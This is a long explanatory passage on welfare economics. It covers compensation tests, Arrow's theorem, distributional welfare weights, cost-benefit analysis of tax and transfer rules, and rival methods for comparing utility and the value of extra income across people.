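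Paul Samuelson concluded in 1950 that ranking one state above another requires comparing every possible division of the goods in one with every possible division of the goods in the other. By that standard, neither S nor T ranks above the other, because Ann could score at most 14 with T's goods and 10 with S's, while Ben could score at most 10 with T's and 14 with S's. Samuelson's test is consistent, but like the Pareto rule, it leaves many cases undecided.

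### When the money adds up and compensation is impossible

Analysts rarely check whether the winners could compensate the losers in actual goods. Instead, they add up everyone's compensating variations and assume that compensation is possible if the total is positive. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that the total can be positive even when the winners could not compensate the losers.

To use Ann and Ben again, suppose the economy always has 4 units of food and 4 of fuel. In state A, Ann has 3 food and all the fuel, and Ben has the other unit of food, so they score 15 and 3. In state B, Ben has all the food and 3 fuel, and Ann has 1 fuel, so they score 3 and 15. In neither state could a trade help one of them without hurting the other. Moving from A to B only takes goods from Ann and gives them to Ben, so he can't compensate her and still be better off.

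The gains and losses can also be added up in money. In state B, Ann and Ben are both content with what they have if food costs £3 and fuel £1. At those prices Ben's goods are worth £15, and he would need only £3 to be as well off as he was in A, so his gain is £12. Ann's goods are worth £1, and she would need £5, the price of five units of fuel, to get back to her old score, so her loss is £4. The total is +£8. Because the example is symmetrical, the total for a move from B back to A is also +£8.

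The error comes from pricing Ann's compensation as though she could buy five units of fuel, when the economy has only four. To restore her to 15 with goods that exist, Ben must give her 3 units of food and 3 of fuel, which puts both back in state A.

This problem arises more generally. Feldman reports a proof by Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson that, for moves between efficient states, the sum of compensating variations is never negative and is generally positive if relative prices change and people adjust what they buy. He also notes that the problem disappears if relative prices stay the same, as cost-benefit studies usually assume. That assumption is reasonable for a bypass but much less so for a large tariff or an energy tax, whose purpose may be to change relative prices.

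Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, point out a related fault. One policy may have a higher average gain than another when an analyst compares each with the status quo, but a negative average gain when she compares it directly with the other. They suggest looking at the median gain as well as the average. In the example with three income groups, the median gain is £20, so the policy passes without the analyst having to compare how strongly people feel. But the median avoids this comparison by ignoring the sizes of most gains and losses. If the poorest households lost £300 instead of £30, the median would still be £20, while the total would fall to −£170.

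### Equal weights are still weights

Hicks rejected averaging because it needs weights, and he added that equal weights "are just one possible system of weights like the rest". That remark also applies to the unweighted total that most analysts now use to carry out his test.

The total gives the correct ranking if a pound brings the same welfare to every household. If a pound brings less to richer households, the total is right only if each unit of their welfare counts for correspondingly more. For instance, if everyone has the same logarithmic utility function, a unit of welfare in a household on £80,000 must count four times as much as one in a household on £20,000.

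Few people would defend either assumption if asked directly. But economists have deliberately made the second one in some climate models, by using what they call Negishi weights. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey cite other recent work that found the same assumption in ordinary welfare studies, where average compensating variation implies weights that favour people with high incomes. Hicks had similarly noticed that Alfred Marshall and A. C. Pigou, two economists of the older school, believed that money matters more to the poor but ignored this when they added up gains.

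An analyst can report a surplus in pounds without making any claim about welfare, much as she might report how many tonnes of steel a bridge needs. But then the surplus alone isn't a reason to adopt the policy, and anyone who treats it as one has made the comparison between people's gains and losses that she avoided.

### What Arrow's theorem does and does not prove

Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), set out a result that limits which rules can rank policies fairly without comparing people.

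Arrow proved that no rule for ranking three or more policies from people's utilities can meet all of the following conditions. The rule must produce a ranking whatever people prefer, and if everyone prefers one policy to another, it must rank that policy higher. Its ranking of two policies must depend only on how people fare under those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. No person can be a dictator whose preferences always decide the outcome. Finally, to exclude comparisons between people, the ranking must stay the same when we replace anyone's utilities with other numbers in the same order.

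Majority voting, though attractive, can fail to rank policies. Suppose the poorest group ranks three policies A, B, C from best to worst, the middle group ranks them B, C, A, and the richest ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle and produce no ranking.

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that cardinal utility doesn't help, even though it records how large each person's gains are on her own scale. If we may look at only two policies, we have only two numbers for each person. The zero and the unit of her scale are arbitrary, so we can turn 5 and 6 into 0 and 100 without changing what they mean. We can interpret the size of the gap only by comparing it with something else, such as a third policy or another person's gap.

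For decades many economists took Arrow's impossibility theorem to show that social judgements require comparisons of welfare between people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, still consider such comparisons the most promising way to avoid Arrow's result. One simple argument for them is that adding up utilities satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions if we allow a common unit.

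Strictly speaking, though, Arrow did not prove that comparisons of welfare are necessary. Baccelli's *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2022) discusses two rules that avoid a common scale by giving up independence. One is the Borda count, in which each person gives a policy one point for every policy she ranks below it. The other is relative utilitarianism, which sets each person's worst policy at 0 and her best at 1, then adds up the results.

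The example with three income groups shows what giving up independence involves. If the only options are the policy and the status quo, relative utilitarianism favours the policy by 2 points, one each from the middle and richest households, to 1 point from the poorest. Suppose officials then add a larger scheme that would cost the poorest household £20 and bring the middle household £200 and the richest £1,100, and that each household's utility rises in proportion to these small sums. The original policy now gives the middle and richest households only a tenth of their best possible gain, so it scores 0.2, while the status quo still scores 1. The status quo now ranks above the policy, although nobody has changed their mind about either. If the larger scheme later turns out to be impossible, the policy ranks above the status quo again.

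Baccelli also argues that these rules still compare people. Relative utilitarianism compares how far a policy takes each person along the range from her worst option to her best, which he counts as comparing welfare. The Borda count compares positions in people's rankings, which he counts as comparing something other than welfare. He describes a third approach, which keeps independence but gives each person's welfare a meaningful zero, so that people's utilities can be multiplied instead of added. Doubling one person's scale doubles the product for every policy and so doesn't change the ranking, but the rule still compares people's *proportional* gains. He concludes that any acceptable rule must compare either people's welfare or some other personal data.

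Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had thought that weaker claim hardly worth making, because even picking a dictator involves comparing people in some respect. But it is useful for cost-benefit analysis, because an unweighted total compares people's money, and its defenders need to explain why money is the right thing to compare. Baccelli adds that whether comparisons are necessary is a separate question from whether they are possible. A follower of Robbins could agree that they are necessary and conclude that no scientific social ranking exists.

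### Will the losers win next time?

Defenders of the unweighted total often answer that we should judge policies together rather than one at a time. In 1941 Hicks argued that if a community made every change that passed the test, almost everyone would probably be better off in the long run, even without compensation.

If the three income groups take turns at losing £30, gaining £20 and gaining £110, every household is £100 better off after three policies. This is a serious argument, and it requires no comparison between people, because each person gains in her own judgment. But it holds only if a different group loses each time. If each group gets the same result every time, the poorest households are £90 worse off after three policies and the richest are £330 better off.

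Willingness to pay rises with income, so an agency that adds it up will tend to choose projects that suit richer people. This is a reason to expect that the winners won't vary enough from project to project for gains and losses to even out. The argument that they will even out works best for policies where income has little effect on who wins, such as the choice between two routes for a road through similar towns.

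### Leaving redistribution to taxes

A stronger defence is that governments have a better tool for helping the poor, the tax system. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1979 that distributional goals should affect taxes but not the choice of programmes. Louis Kaplow, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed the case by pairing each policy with a change in income tax that offsets its distributional effects.

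Suppose the government adopts the policy in the example and also raises the tax on households earning £80,000 by £109 and on those earning £40,000 by £19, and cuts it by £31 for those earning £20,000. Every household ends up £1 better off, and the government has £97 left to spend for each set of three households. The tax change doesn't discourage work the way higher taxes on high incomes usually do, because the policy on its own raises the reward for earning £80,000 instead of £20,000 by £140, and the tax change removes exactly that amount.

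This also gives Kaplow an argument against favouring projects that help the poor. If households lose a project's benefits as their income rises, the project discourages work as a tax would. Choosing an inferior project because it helps the poor therefore discourages work, as redistribution usually does, and also gives up the extra benefits of the better project. Harberger, too, objects to weights partly because they could justify waste.

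The reasoning is sound under its assumptions, but two of them are demanding. The first is that everybody with the same income gains or loses the same amount. If half the poorest households lose £60 and the other half lose nothing, a tax cut of £31 leaves the first half £29 worse off, and an income tax can't treat the two halves differently. The second is that somebody changes the tax. A transport department that builds a road can't change the income tax itself, and if no one else does so, the paired tax change is another form of hypothetical compensation.

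Leaving redistribution to the tax system still requires comparing people, because someone at the treasury has to decide how much a pound matters to a household on £20,000. Hicks conceded in a footnote that his approach could not identify which way of raising a given revenue involves the least sacrifice, because that is impossible without comparing people.

### Pricing the compensation

Hicks also saw that paying compensation has costs of its own, because almost any way of doing it, such as rearranging taxes, affects how much people produce. He thought economists should count these effects before approving a reform, and expected that many reforms with small gains would then fail.

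Nathaniel Hendren's *Efficient Welfare Weights* (2017) turned this into a set of numbers. Kaplow's offsetting tax does not reduce work, because the policy itself had made high earnings more attractive. But if the richest households would keep their £110 whatever they earned, taking it back through income tax would weaken their reason to earn. The government would then have to take more than a pound's worth of benefit from them to deliver a pound to the poor.

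Hendren used American tax returns for 2012 and estimates of how people respond to taxes, and concluded that making taxes less progressive could turn $1 of gains to the poor into $1.50 to $2 of gains to the rich. He therefore gives gains to the poor roughly 1.5 to 2 times the weight of gains to the rich. Economists call these inverse-optimum weights because finding them reverses the usual problem of choosing the best tax system. They start with existing taxes and work out which weights would make those taxes the best available.

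Suppose we give the poorest group in the example a weight of 2, the middle group 1.5 and the richest 1. The weighted total is −£60 + £30 + £110 = +£80, so the policy still passes. It would fail if the poorest households lost more than £70 each, compared with £130 each without weights.

The weights measure what it costs to move money between people, not how much good the money does, so even someone who cared nothing about the poor could use them. This appeals to anyone who wants to avoid comparing welfare, but it limits what the weights can show. A different tax system would produce different weights even if every household's life stayed the same, and passing shows only that a policy could be part of a package that helps everyone.

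Hendren and Ben Sprung-Keyser have since popularised a measure called the marginal value of public funds, which divides what the beneficiaries would pay for a policy by its net cost to the government. Brookings (2026) reports that it has become more popular among academic economists in recent years. The measure openly leaves the comparison between people to the reader, who has to decide, for example, whether a programme that gives poor families $1.50 of benefit for each dollar spent is better than one that gives rich families $2.

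### Rules that mainly move money

These refinements do not address the most obvious objection to compensation tests, which is that losers are seldom compensated. Hicks wrote that reformers had usually gone ahead without compensation, so economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". He did not think losers were always owed compensation, but he thought economists should make a habit of designing it alongside each reform.

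The objection is strongest for taxes and benefits, because the purpose of these policies is to move money between people. An American dispute shows what happens when officials apply an unweighted total to such rules. The White House requires federal agencies to prepare cost-benefit analyses of major regulations, and its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews them. Nou, Weisbach and Daniel Hemel explain in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Tax Regulations* that official guidance seems to treat tax revenue as a transfer and not as a benefit, on the grounds that estimates should reflect the real resources a rule uses up.

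Equitable Growth (2021), a research organisation in Washington, imagines a rule that raises $150 from rich taxpayers, who also spend $20 on accountants and lawyers to work around it. If the analyst cancels the $150 the taxpayers lose against the $150 the government gains, only the $20 cost remains. Any rule that raises revenue and causes some paperwork looks bad by this method, whoever pays and whatever the government does with the money.

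Leiserson's October 2026 proposal, *Reforming regulation*, gives a real example. In 2024 the US Treasury announced several measures against a tax avoidance strategy used by large partnerships, and expected them to raise more than $100 billion over ten years. The Trump administration later moved to reverse one of them. Its cost-benefit analysis found only one material economic effect, a $163 million saving in businesses' compliance costs, and didn't count the lost revenue.

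Greg Leiserson of New York University's Tax Law Center proposes ending the cost-benefit requirement for tax and transfer rules, along with OIRA's power to approve them. Tax rules were exempt for most of the past 40 years, but the Trump administration revoked the exemption in each of its two terms. Leiserson would restore it and create similar exemptions for Social Security, the health programmes Medicare and Medicaid, the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces and food assistance. Agencies could exempt other transfer rules case by case. These changes would not require legislation.

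His main reason is that the analysis leaves out the rules' purpose, and so biases officials against raising revenue and moving resources to people who have less. He adds that it gives critics a misleading argument, which may also cause trouble in court, and that it delays rules and wastes staff time. This matters because transfer rules made up about half of the rules OIRA reviewed between 2002 and 2023.

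Leiserson would still have agencies publish an analysis of these rules, but they would choose the kind that suited the decision. In an article that Speck (2026) excerpts in *Leiserson & Bryant*, he and his colleague Kathleen Bryant write that economic analysis helps when it lets policymakers judge whether a rule's compliance costs are worth bearing. An agency that chooses its own method may choose a flattering one, but requiring a net total would not solve that problem. Brookings (2018) advised against calculating a net total for tax regulations because it would require controversial assumptions about the value of revenue and about who ought to bear the tax. It recommended reporting the revenue raised and the burden imposed instead.

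The proposal fits well with the view that redistribution should be done through taxes. Leiserson accepts ordinary cost-benefit analysis where its conventions make sense, as for many environmental rules. But people who justify an unweighted total for those rules by saying that the poor will be helped through taxes can't consistently judge tax rules by a method that doesn't count redistribution as a benefit.

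## Choosing a scale on which different people's gains can be compared

To compare people's gains, an analyst has to put their welfare on one scale. Nebel (2023) points out in *Ethics without numbers* that a person's welfare, like her mass, is not itself a number. The number assigned to it depends on the units, and rescaling people's utilities by different factors can reverse a result, as it did for Jim and Sue. Before adding up gains, the analyst must therefore say what she treats as equal between people, such as a situation in which they are all equally well off or a change that does them all the same amount of good.

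Since choices between gambles leave the unit and the zero of each person's utility, *u*, open, Adler and Decancq write her welfare as *su* + *t* and let the analyst pick *s* and *t*. A larger *s* makes her gains and losses count for more, and a larger *t* makes her count as better off. People with the same preferences get the same two numbers, but people with different preferences may not. (The formula assumes that choices between gambles reveal how much welfare people gain, which some economists dispute.)

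### One function for everyone

The simplest solution is to give everybody the same utility function, so that one *s* and one *t* work for everyone. Adler and Decancq defend a modest version of this idea, which is that two people who are alike in everything that determines welfare, including their preferences, must be equally well off. That is hard to deny, but it helps only with people who have the same preferences. In *Fair Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) call the common assumption of identical utility functions unrealistic, because studies have found that people differ substantially in how much they dislike risk.

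People may also differ in how much they can benefit from money. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, cites several studies suggesting that an extra pound does less for someone in poor health whose insurance covers the medical bills, because illness limits what she can enjoy buying. If she pays the bills herself, an extra pound may do more for her. In the insured case, a utilitarian would favour moving money from a sick household to a healthy one with the same income. A prioritarian might refuse because the sick household is already worse off.

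The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an extreme case of differing capacities, a "utility monster" that turns tiny amounts of resources into enormous gains in welfare. Hammitt thinks it impractical to adjust for such differences because it is so hard to identify a utility monster or rule one out. He suggests relying on characteristics that others can reasonably observe, and notes that applied studies have used income, health and life expectancy. Analysts who follow this advice treat people in the same observable circumstances alike, even though their capacities may differ.

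### Fixing two points, or one

An analyst who accepts that utility functions differ can choose two situations and treat everyone as equally well off in each. Under the zero-one rule, she gives everyone a utility of 0 in the worse situation and 1 in the better one, which determines both *s* and *t*. Relative utilitarianism applies this rule to each person's worst and best options. Adler prefers a low and a high situation in which people seem equally well off whatever their preferences.

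The rule is old, and economists have criticised it almost as often as they have proposed it. Critics say the best option may mean much more to one person than to another. Defenders have often replied that they never claimed otherwise, and that they treat everyone's best option as equivalent for the sake of fairness.

Fleurbaey and Zuber propose fixing the scale at a single point, the poverty line. They scale everyone's utility so that people at the line are equally well off and would gain equally from an extra pound.

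The choice between these methods can reverse a conclusion. Suppose Ann's utility is logarithmic in her income and Ben's is linear in his, so Ann dislikes gambling with money and Ben doesn't mind it. Both have incomes of £30,000. On the zero-one scale, with 0 at £10,000 and 1 at £90,000, an income of *y* gives Ann a utility of ln(*y*/10,000)/ln 9 and Ben a utility of (*y* − 10,000)/80,000. If their utility functions are instead scaled to have the same level and slope at £10,000, Ann's utility is ln(*y*/10,000) and Ben's is (*y* − 10,000)/10,000.

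| Scale | Ann's utility at £30,000 | Ben's utility at £30,000 | Ann's gain from £1,000 | Ben's gain from £1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 at £10,000 and 1 at £90,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0149 | 0.0125 |
| Level and slope matched at £10,000 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 0.033 | 0.100 |

On the zero-one scale, Ben is worse off and Ann would gain more from £1,000. On the matched scale, Ann is worse off and Ben would gain about three times as much as Ann. The results reverse, though neither person has changed, because a curve that flattens out lies above a straight line between two points where they meet, but lies below the line everywhere else if it touches it at one point with the same slope.

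The comparison also depends on where the reference points are set. If the upper one were £50,000 instead of £90,000, Ann would still count as better off, but Ben would gain more from the £1,000 (0.025 against 0.020). Fleurbaey and Zuber note that the zero-one rule approaches their own method as the two points converge.

They have two complaints about the zero-one rule. The first is that it counts a cautious person as better off than a bold one at every income between the two points, although people usually think of risk aversion as a burden. The second is that when the upper point is the poverty line, the rule can favour people above the line over people below it. Suppose utility is 0 at £2,500 and 1 at a poverty line of £10,000. An extra pound for Ann, who has £9,000, then counts for only 60% as much as an extra pound for Ben, who has £11,000, so a utilitarian would take money from Ann and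 give it to Ben.

Matching the slopes at the line prevents this. As long as nobody's marginal utility rises with income, a pound is worth at least the common amount to anyone below the line and at most that amount to anyone above it. But the comparison now depends heavily on where the line is set. At an income of £30,000, an extra pound is worth three times as much to Ben as to Ann if the line is £10,000, but only one and a half times as much if it is £20,000. Hammitt points out that poverty lines are difficult to define, and that someone still has to judge that different people are equally well off at the line. Fleurbaey and Zuber say only that their proposal deserves consideration.

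### Hausman's argument against preference satisfaction

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks that many economists have no choice of scale, because they equate a person's welfare with the satisfaction of her preferences. Her preferences are satisfied when the world is as she wants it to be, whatever she feels about it. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Hausman (1995) takes this view literally. A person's utility then indicates only how high the state of the world stands in her preference ranking, so comparing Ira's utility with Jill's means comparing how high it stands in his ranking and in hers.

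Ordinal utility almost never lets us compare how high two people stand in their own rankings. Counting the options above and below each person's position doesn't work, because there is no single right way to count options, and once we include gambles there are infinitely many on both sides. We can tell only whether someone is at the top, at the bottom or somewhere in between. If each person's scale has a top and a bottom, cardinal utility lets us say what fraction of the way up Ira stands and compare it with Jill's. This is the zero-one rule again, but Hausman applies it to everything a person has conceived of, not just the available options.

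Hausman's argument, which doesn't appeal to fairness, is that the world satisfies none of Ira's preferences at the bottom of Ira's ranking and none of Jill's at the bottom of hers. Someone who insists that Jill is worse off at the bottom of her ranking than Ira is at the bottom of his must be thinking of something else, such as how miserable she would be. In Hausman's view, that person has given up the theory that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences.

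He then argues that the rule's results are unacceptable. If Jill's ideal life is a cottage with a garden, while Ira's requires a private island, then in identical cottages Jill may be close to 1 and Ira close to 0. Ira would then count as far worse off, and a prioritarian would give him the stronger claim to help. People who are good at imagining bliss also count as worse off, for the same reason. Hausman concludes that welfare can't be preference satisfaction, because any theory of welfare has to support comparisons that we can accept.

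The rule would also be hard to apply to money. Ann's logarithmic utility has no maximum or minimum, and Ben's utility has no maximum. They could be compared in the earlier example only because it set limits of £10,000 and £90,000.

Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1996), a reply to Hausman's paper of the same title, rejects his arguments that only the zero-one rule will do. She adds that his demand for acceptable comparisons, if it were right, would undermine other plausible accounts of what is good for people. The claim about the zero-one rule can certainly be resisted. The rule is a natural way to measure the fraction of a person's wishes that are satisfied, but Jill's preferences can determine which of two lives is better for her even if that fraction does not measure her welfare. Comparing her welfare with Ira's then requires a further standard.

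### Preferences about being someone else

Harsanyi looked for that standard in preferences between living as different people, with their positions and tastes. For example, someone might rank living Ann's life, with Ann's preferences, on £30,000 against living Ben's life, with Ben's preferences, on £25,000. Philosophers call these extended preferences. They could provide a single scale for everyone if everyone had the same ones.

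Harsanyi assumed that people would agree on how to rank lives. An influential argument for this is that preferences have causes, such as upbringing, and if we include all those causes in the description of each life, nothing seems to be left to make two people rank the lives differently. Broome replies that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects, the things being ranked. Ann and Ben may both be ranking a life that includes a strict upbringing, but their rankings are shaped by the different upbringings they actually had, so they may still disagree.

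Hausman's more basic objection is that it's unclear whose preferences should count. Whether Ira is better off than Jill shouldn't depend on what bystanders want. Some people might prefer Jill's life because it is nobler, even if they think it is worse for her. Others might prefer Ira's life because they think he is better off, but then they have already compared how well off the two are, so their preference can't be the basis of that comparison.

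In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) think that the idea of an extended preference makes more sense than others have supposed, but they don't consider it a promising way to compare people's welfare. In another paper, *Aggregating extended preferences*, they show that the approach faces a problem related to Arrow's theorem. If Ann would rather be Ben and Ben would rather be Ann, somebody has to combine their views into one ranking of lives, and conditions like Arrow's prevent this. They recommend giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the comparison between Ann's life and Ben's may depend on how people rank other lives.

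Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, found a similar obstacle to merging people's conflicting welfare comparisons into a single set. If the comparisons cover only levels and differences of welfare, any method that meets his mild conditions must adopt one person's comparisons and ignore everyone else's. The analyst can combine different people's views if it is also meaningful to say that one person is, for example, twice as well off as another, which is a strong assumption.

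### Equivalent income

Another approach uses people's ordinary preferences and a reference situation chosen by the analyst. A person's equivalent income is the income at which she would find a life with everything else at its reference level exactly as good as her actual life.

For example, Maya earns £40,000 and has chronic back pain. She would be just as content with £30,000 and good health, so if good health is the reference, her equivalent income is £30,000. Tom is healthy and earns £32,000, so Maya counts as worse off. But suppose Tom cares less about pain and would accept the same condition for an extra £2,000 a year. If the analyst used back pain as the reference instead, Tom's equivalent income would be £34,000 and Maya's £40,000, so Maya would count as better off.

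Adler and Decancq report an argument by Marc Fleurbaey and Erik Schokkaert for using good health as the reference. If nobody were ill, we could reasonably compare people by income without asking how much each would pay to avoid illness. If everyone had back pain, this would be much less reasonable, because some people would mind the pain more than others. The argument works well for health, but it's harder to find an equally natural reference for working hours or family life. Some economists let the reference differ between people, using whatever each person considers best.

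Equivalent income ignores attitudes to risk, so it gives a third result, that Ann and Ben are equally well off if both have £30,000 and nothing else in their lives differs. An analyst who adds up equivalent incomes treats each pound of equivalent income as the same gain for everyone. If she thinks a pound does more for the poor, she has to convert the pounds to another scale, which requires a further judgement.

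A related measure, money-metric utility, is the lowest income with which a person could buy, at fixed reference prices, something she likes as much as what she has. In 1988 Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson objected that a prioritarian who uses this measure may reject some transfers of goods from richer people to poorer ones. Kristof Bosmans and colleagues later questioned whether this is a fault, because the richer person may value the goods highly while the poorer one has little use for them.

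The choice of measure sometimes matters a lot in practice. Koen Decancq and Dirk Neumann compared equivalent income with a measure based on attitudes to risk, using data on about 20,000 Germans. The two measures gave results on who was worst off that were closer to each other than to the results from income, life satisfaction or an index of objective conditions. But when Decancq and Schokkaert studied whether Russia had made social progress between 1995 and 2005, they found some substantial differences between the two measures.

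### Lists of goods

On an objective list theory, a person's welfare consists in having certain goods, whether or not the person wants them. The philosopher John Finnis lists life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities, which are opportunities to do and be certain things, includes bodily health, affiliation and control over one's environment. On the simplest version of this view, two people with the same goods are equally well off, so comparing their welfare doesn't require matching one personal scale to another.

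Lists also allow the seemingly obvious principle that anyone with more of every good is better off than anyone with less, but Fleurbaey and Alain Trannoy proved that this principle conflicts with respecting preferences. Suppose one job has high pay and little free time, and another has low pay and plenty of free time. Maya much prefers the high-paid job and Tom much prefers the low-paid one. Suppose also that Tom would get slightly more pay and free time than Maya in the high-paid job, and Maya would get slightly more of both than Tom in the low-paid job. Tom in the high-paid job is then better off than Maya in the high-paid job, according to the principle. Maya is better off in the high-paid job than in the low-paid one, because she prefers it. Maya in the low-paid job is better off than Tom in the low-paid job, again according to the principle. And Tom is better off in the low-paid job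 than in the high-paid one, because he prefers it. Together, these comparisons imply that Tom in the high-paid job is better off than he is in that same job, which is impossible.

Someone who keeps the principle must sometimes overrule people about their own lives. Adler and Decancq object that an official who does this substitutes her own judgement of what makes a person's life go well for his. She must also decide how much health a given amount of knowledge is worth, and Adler and Decancq know of no ready-made theory for this. The United Nations' Human Development Index uses an average, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lets visitors to its Better Life Index website choose their own weights for 11 aspects of life.

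### A common unit built from rankings

All these methods add something to people's preferences, such as a poverty line, a reference level of health or a list of goods. Without such an addition, it is hard to answer Arrow's question to utilitarians: "What are those objects we are adding up?" In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) look for an answer that uses only ordinal preferences.

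They begin with a simple case. Suppose everyone's utility is the number of loaves in a bundle of goods plus some personal function of the other goods. One more loaf then raises everybody's utility by exactly 1, whatever the bundle contains, so the loaf can serve as a common unit. Caradonna and Raines generalise the loaf to what they call a virtual commodity, a family of changes to the state of society. Write φₜ(*x*) for the result of adding *t* units of the commodity to a state *x*. Adding two units and then three must have the same effect as adding five at once. The commodity is a unit for a utility function *u* if

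*u*(φₜ(*x*)) = *u*(*x*) + *t*

for every state *x* and every possible amount *t*. They call a group's utility functions comparable if one virtual commodity is a unit for all of them. The changes can be described without mentioning anyone's preferences, so they can serve as an outside measuring stick.

Apart from a technical condition, such a unit exists whenever, in every state, some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate. Mathematically, no set of weights that sum to 1, with negative weights allowed, may make the gradients of the utility functions cancel out. (A gradient lists how fast a person's utility rises with each feature of the state.)

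The condition can fail because people's interests are too opposed. If the only possible states are divisions of a fixed sum among three people, no change helps all of them, so there is no common unit. The condition also fails if two people rank the states in the same way but one person's utility is a curved function of the other's. Suppose one person's utility equals an amount of money and the other's equals the natural logarithm of that amount. A change that always adds 0.1 to the logarithm raises the amount by about 10.5%, which is about £1,050 at £10,000 and £3,150 at £30,000. The change therefore doesn't add a fixed amount to the first person's utility.

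When a unit exists, it is often not the only one. Caradonna and Raines consider lotteries over money prizes, assuming that everyone prefers more money to less. One unit moves a little probability from the lowest prize to the highest, and adding utilities in this unit gives relative utilitarianism. Moving probability between other prizes instead changes how much each person counts. A different kind of unit raises the chances of all prizes except the lowest by the same proportion, and leads to a rule that multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. If preferences are varied enough, these units and mixtures of them are the only ones.

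This narrows the choice of unit considerably. Under the theory, once the planner has a unit, she must add up people's utilities if she meets conditions like Arrow's, treats everyone alike and uses only comparisons in that unit. But Caradonna and Raines say that choosing among several units takes further economic or moral considerations. They also do not claim to measure how much welfare people really have. If a common unit exists, it is consistent to treat the utility numbers as if they were on one scale.

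For policies that change private incomes, their test rules out very little. If Ann and Ben each care only about their own income, their utilities have more than one possible common unit. A unit that raises Ann's income by 1% and Ben's by about £100 produces the scale matched at £10,000, while one that raises Ann's by 1% and Ben's by about £360 produces the zero-one scale. Both scales pass the test but rank Ann's and Ben's gains from £1,000 differently. Neither shows who is worse off, because a common unit does not fix each person's zero point.

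The same freedom to choose a scale can decide whether the policy with three income groups passes. If an analyst counts £1 as one unit for every household, the total is the unweighted +£100. If she equates £1 for the poorest household with £2 for the middle one and £4 for the richest, the total is −30 + 10 + 27.5, or +7.5 units, and the policy still passes. If she equates £1 for the poorest with £4 for the middle and £16 for the richest, the total is about −18 units, and the policy fails.

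Caradonna and Raines also apply their theory to taxes. In their example, a government can tax either of two goods to raise the same revenue from three households. The richest has twice the income of each of the others and spends 80% of it on the first good. Adding up money-metric utilities favours taxing the second good. But those utilities have no common unit, and when Caradonna and Raines use utilities that do, taxing the first good is better. This is a good reason to distrust sums of money-metric utilities. However, their unit is a proportional increase in everything a household consumes, so a 1% loss counts the same for the richest household as for the others. Anyone who uses this unit is therefore assuming that a pound matters half as much to a household with twice the income.

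### Equivalence scales in official statistics

Government statisticians routinely compare people's living standards when they report on poverty and inequality. A family of four needs more money than a person living alone to reach the same standard of living, but not four times as much, because its members share a kitchen and heating. Statisticians allow for this by dividing household income by a number called an equivalence scale. The European Union's statistical office uses a scale that counts the first adult as 1, each other person aged 14 or over as 0.5, and each younger child as 0.3. A couple with two young children counts as 2.1, so a couple like this with £42,000 has the same "equivalised" income as a single adult with £20,000.

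Another common scale is the square root of the number of people in the household, which gives the same family an equivalised income of £21,000. The family is therefore worse off than a single adult on £20,500 by the European scale, but better off by the square-root scale.

Both scales hold material living standards equal and leave out the happiness parents get from having children. Records of what families buy can help set the numbers but can't fully determine them, because purchases don't show how much welfare a pound brings.

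Equivalence scales are designed to compare levels of living standards, and using them to compare gains requires the analyst to decide whether to count households or people. If the family on £42,000 and the single adult on £20,000 each receive £100, equivalised income rises by about £48 in the family and by £100 for the single adult. The single adult therefore gains more if the analyst counts households. If the analyst counts people, the family gains more, about £190 in total, because all four members benefit from the rise in its equivalised income.

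Household size can also change who counts as poor in the example with three income groups. If the households on £20,000 are single adults and those on £40,000 are couples with two young children, the couples have an equivalised income of about £19,000 on the European scale, so the households that lose £30 are no longer the worst off.

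## Estimating the value of extra income from choices and taxes

Most analysts who compare gains across incomes set aside the rival scales and assume that everyone has the same utility function of income. They still need to know its shape, especially how fast the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. Economists have tried to estimate this from how people insure themselves and save, and from how governments tax them.

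### One function and one number

The usual choice is

u(y) = y^(1−η)/(1−η), or ln y when η = 1

where *y* is income. An extra pound is then worth y^(−η). The number η (eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility. When income rises by 1%, the value of a further pound falls by about η%. Since η is the same at every income, one number is enough to compare any two households.

At η = 0, an extra pound is worth the same to everyone, as in an unweighted total. Each time income doubles, the value of an extra pound halves if η = 1 and falls to a quarter if η = 2. At η = 2, raising someone's income from £10,000 to £20,000 therefore does more good than raising it from £20,000 to any higher amount.

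*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the UK Treasury, suggests testing a value of η by imagining a transfer that loses some of the money. Suppose the government takes £1 from a household with an income of £40,000 and gives what is left to one with an income of £20,000. At η = 1, the transfer raises total welfare if less than 50p is lost. The limit rises to about 65p at η = 1.5 and 75p at η = 2.

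The policy with three income groups passes at η = 1 and fails at η = 1.5. The result changes at about 1.2, so a fairly small error in η could reverse it.

### Gambles and insurance

Suppose a woman faces an even chance of an income of £20,000 or £80,000. The average is £50,000, but she would probably accept a lower guaranteed income instead. If the least she would accept is £40,000, her choice fits η = 1, because ln 40,000 lies halfway between ln 20,000 and ln 80,000. If the least is £32,000, it fits η = 2. This calculation assumes that she judges a gamble by the average utility of its outcomes.

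Few people face gambles this simple, so some researchers use insurance instead. Insurers charge more in premiums than they pay out in claims, which means that buyers accept a loss on average in order to avoid risk. In a model that George Szpiro published in 1986, someone with wealth *W* buys an amount of cover

I = W − λW/η

where λ is the insurers' mark-up, premiums minus claims as a share of claims. With a mark-up of 40%, a person with η = 2 insures 80% of her wealth and a person with η = 1 insures 60%.

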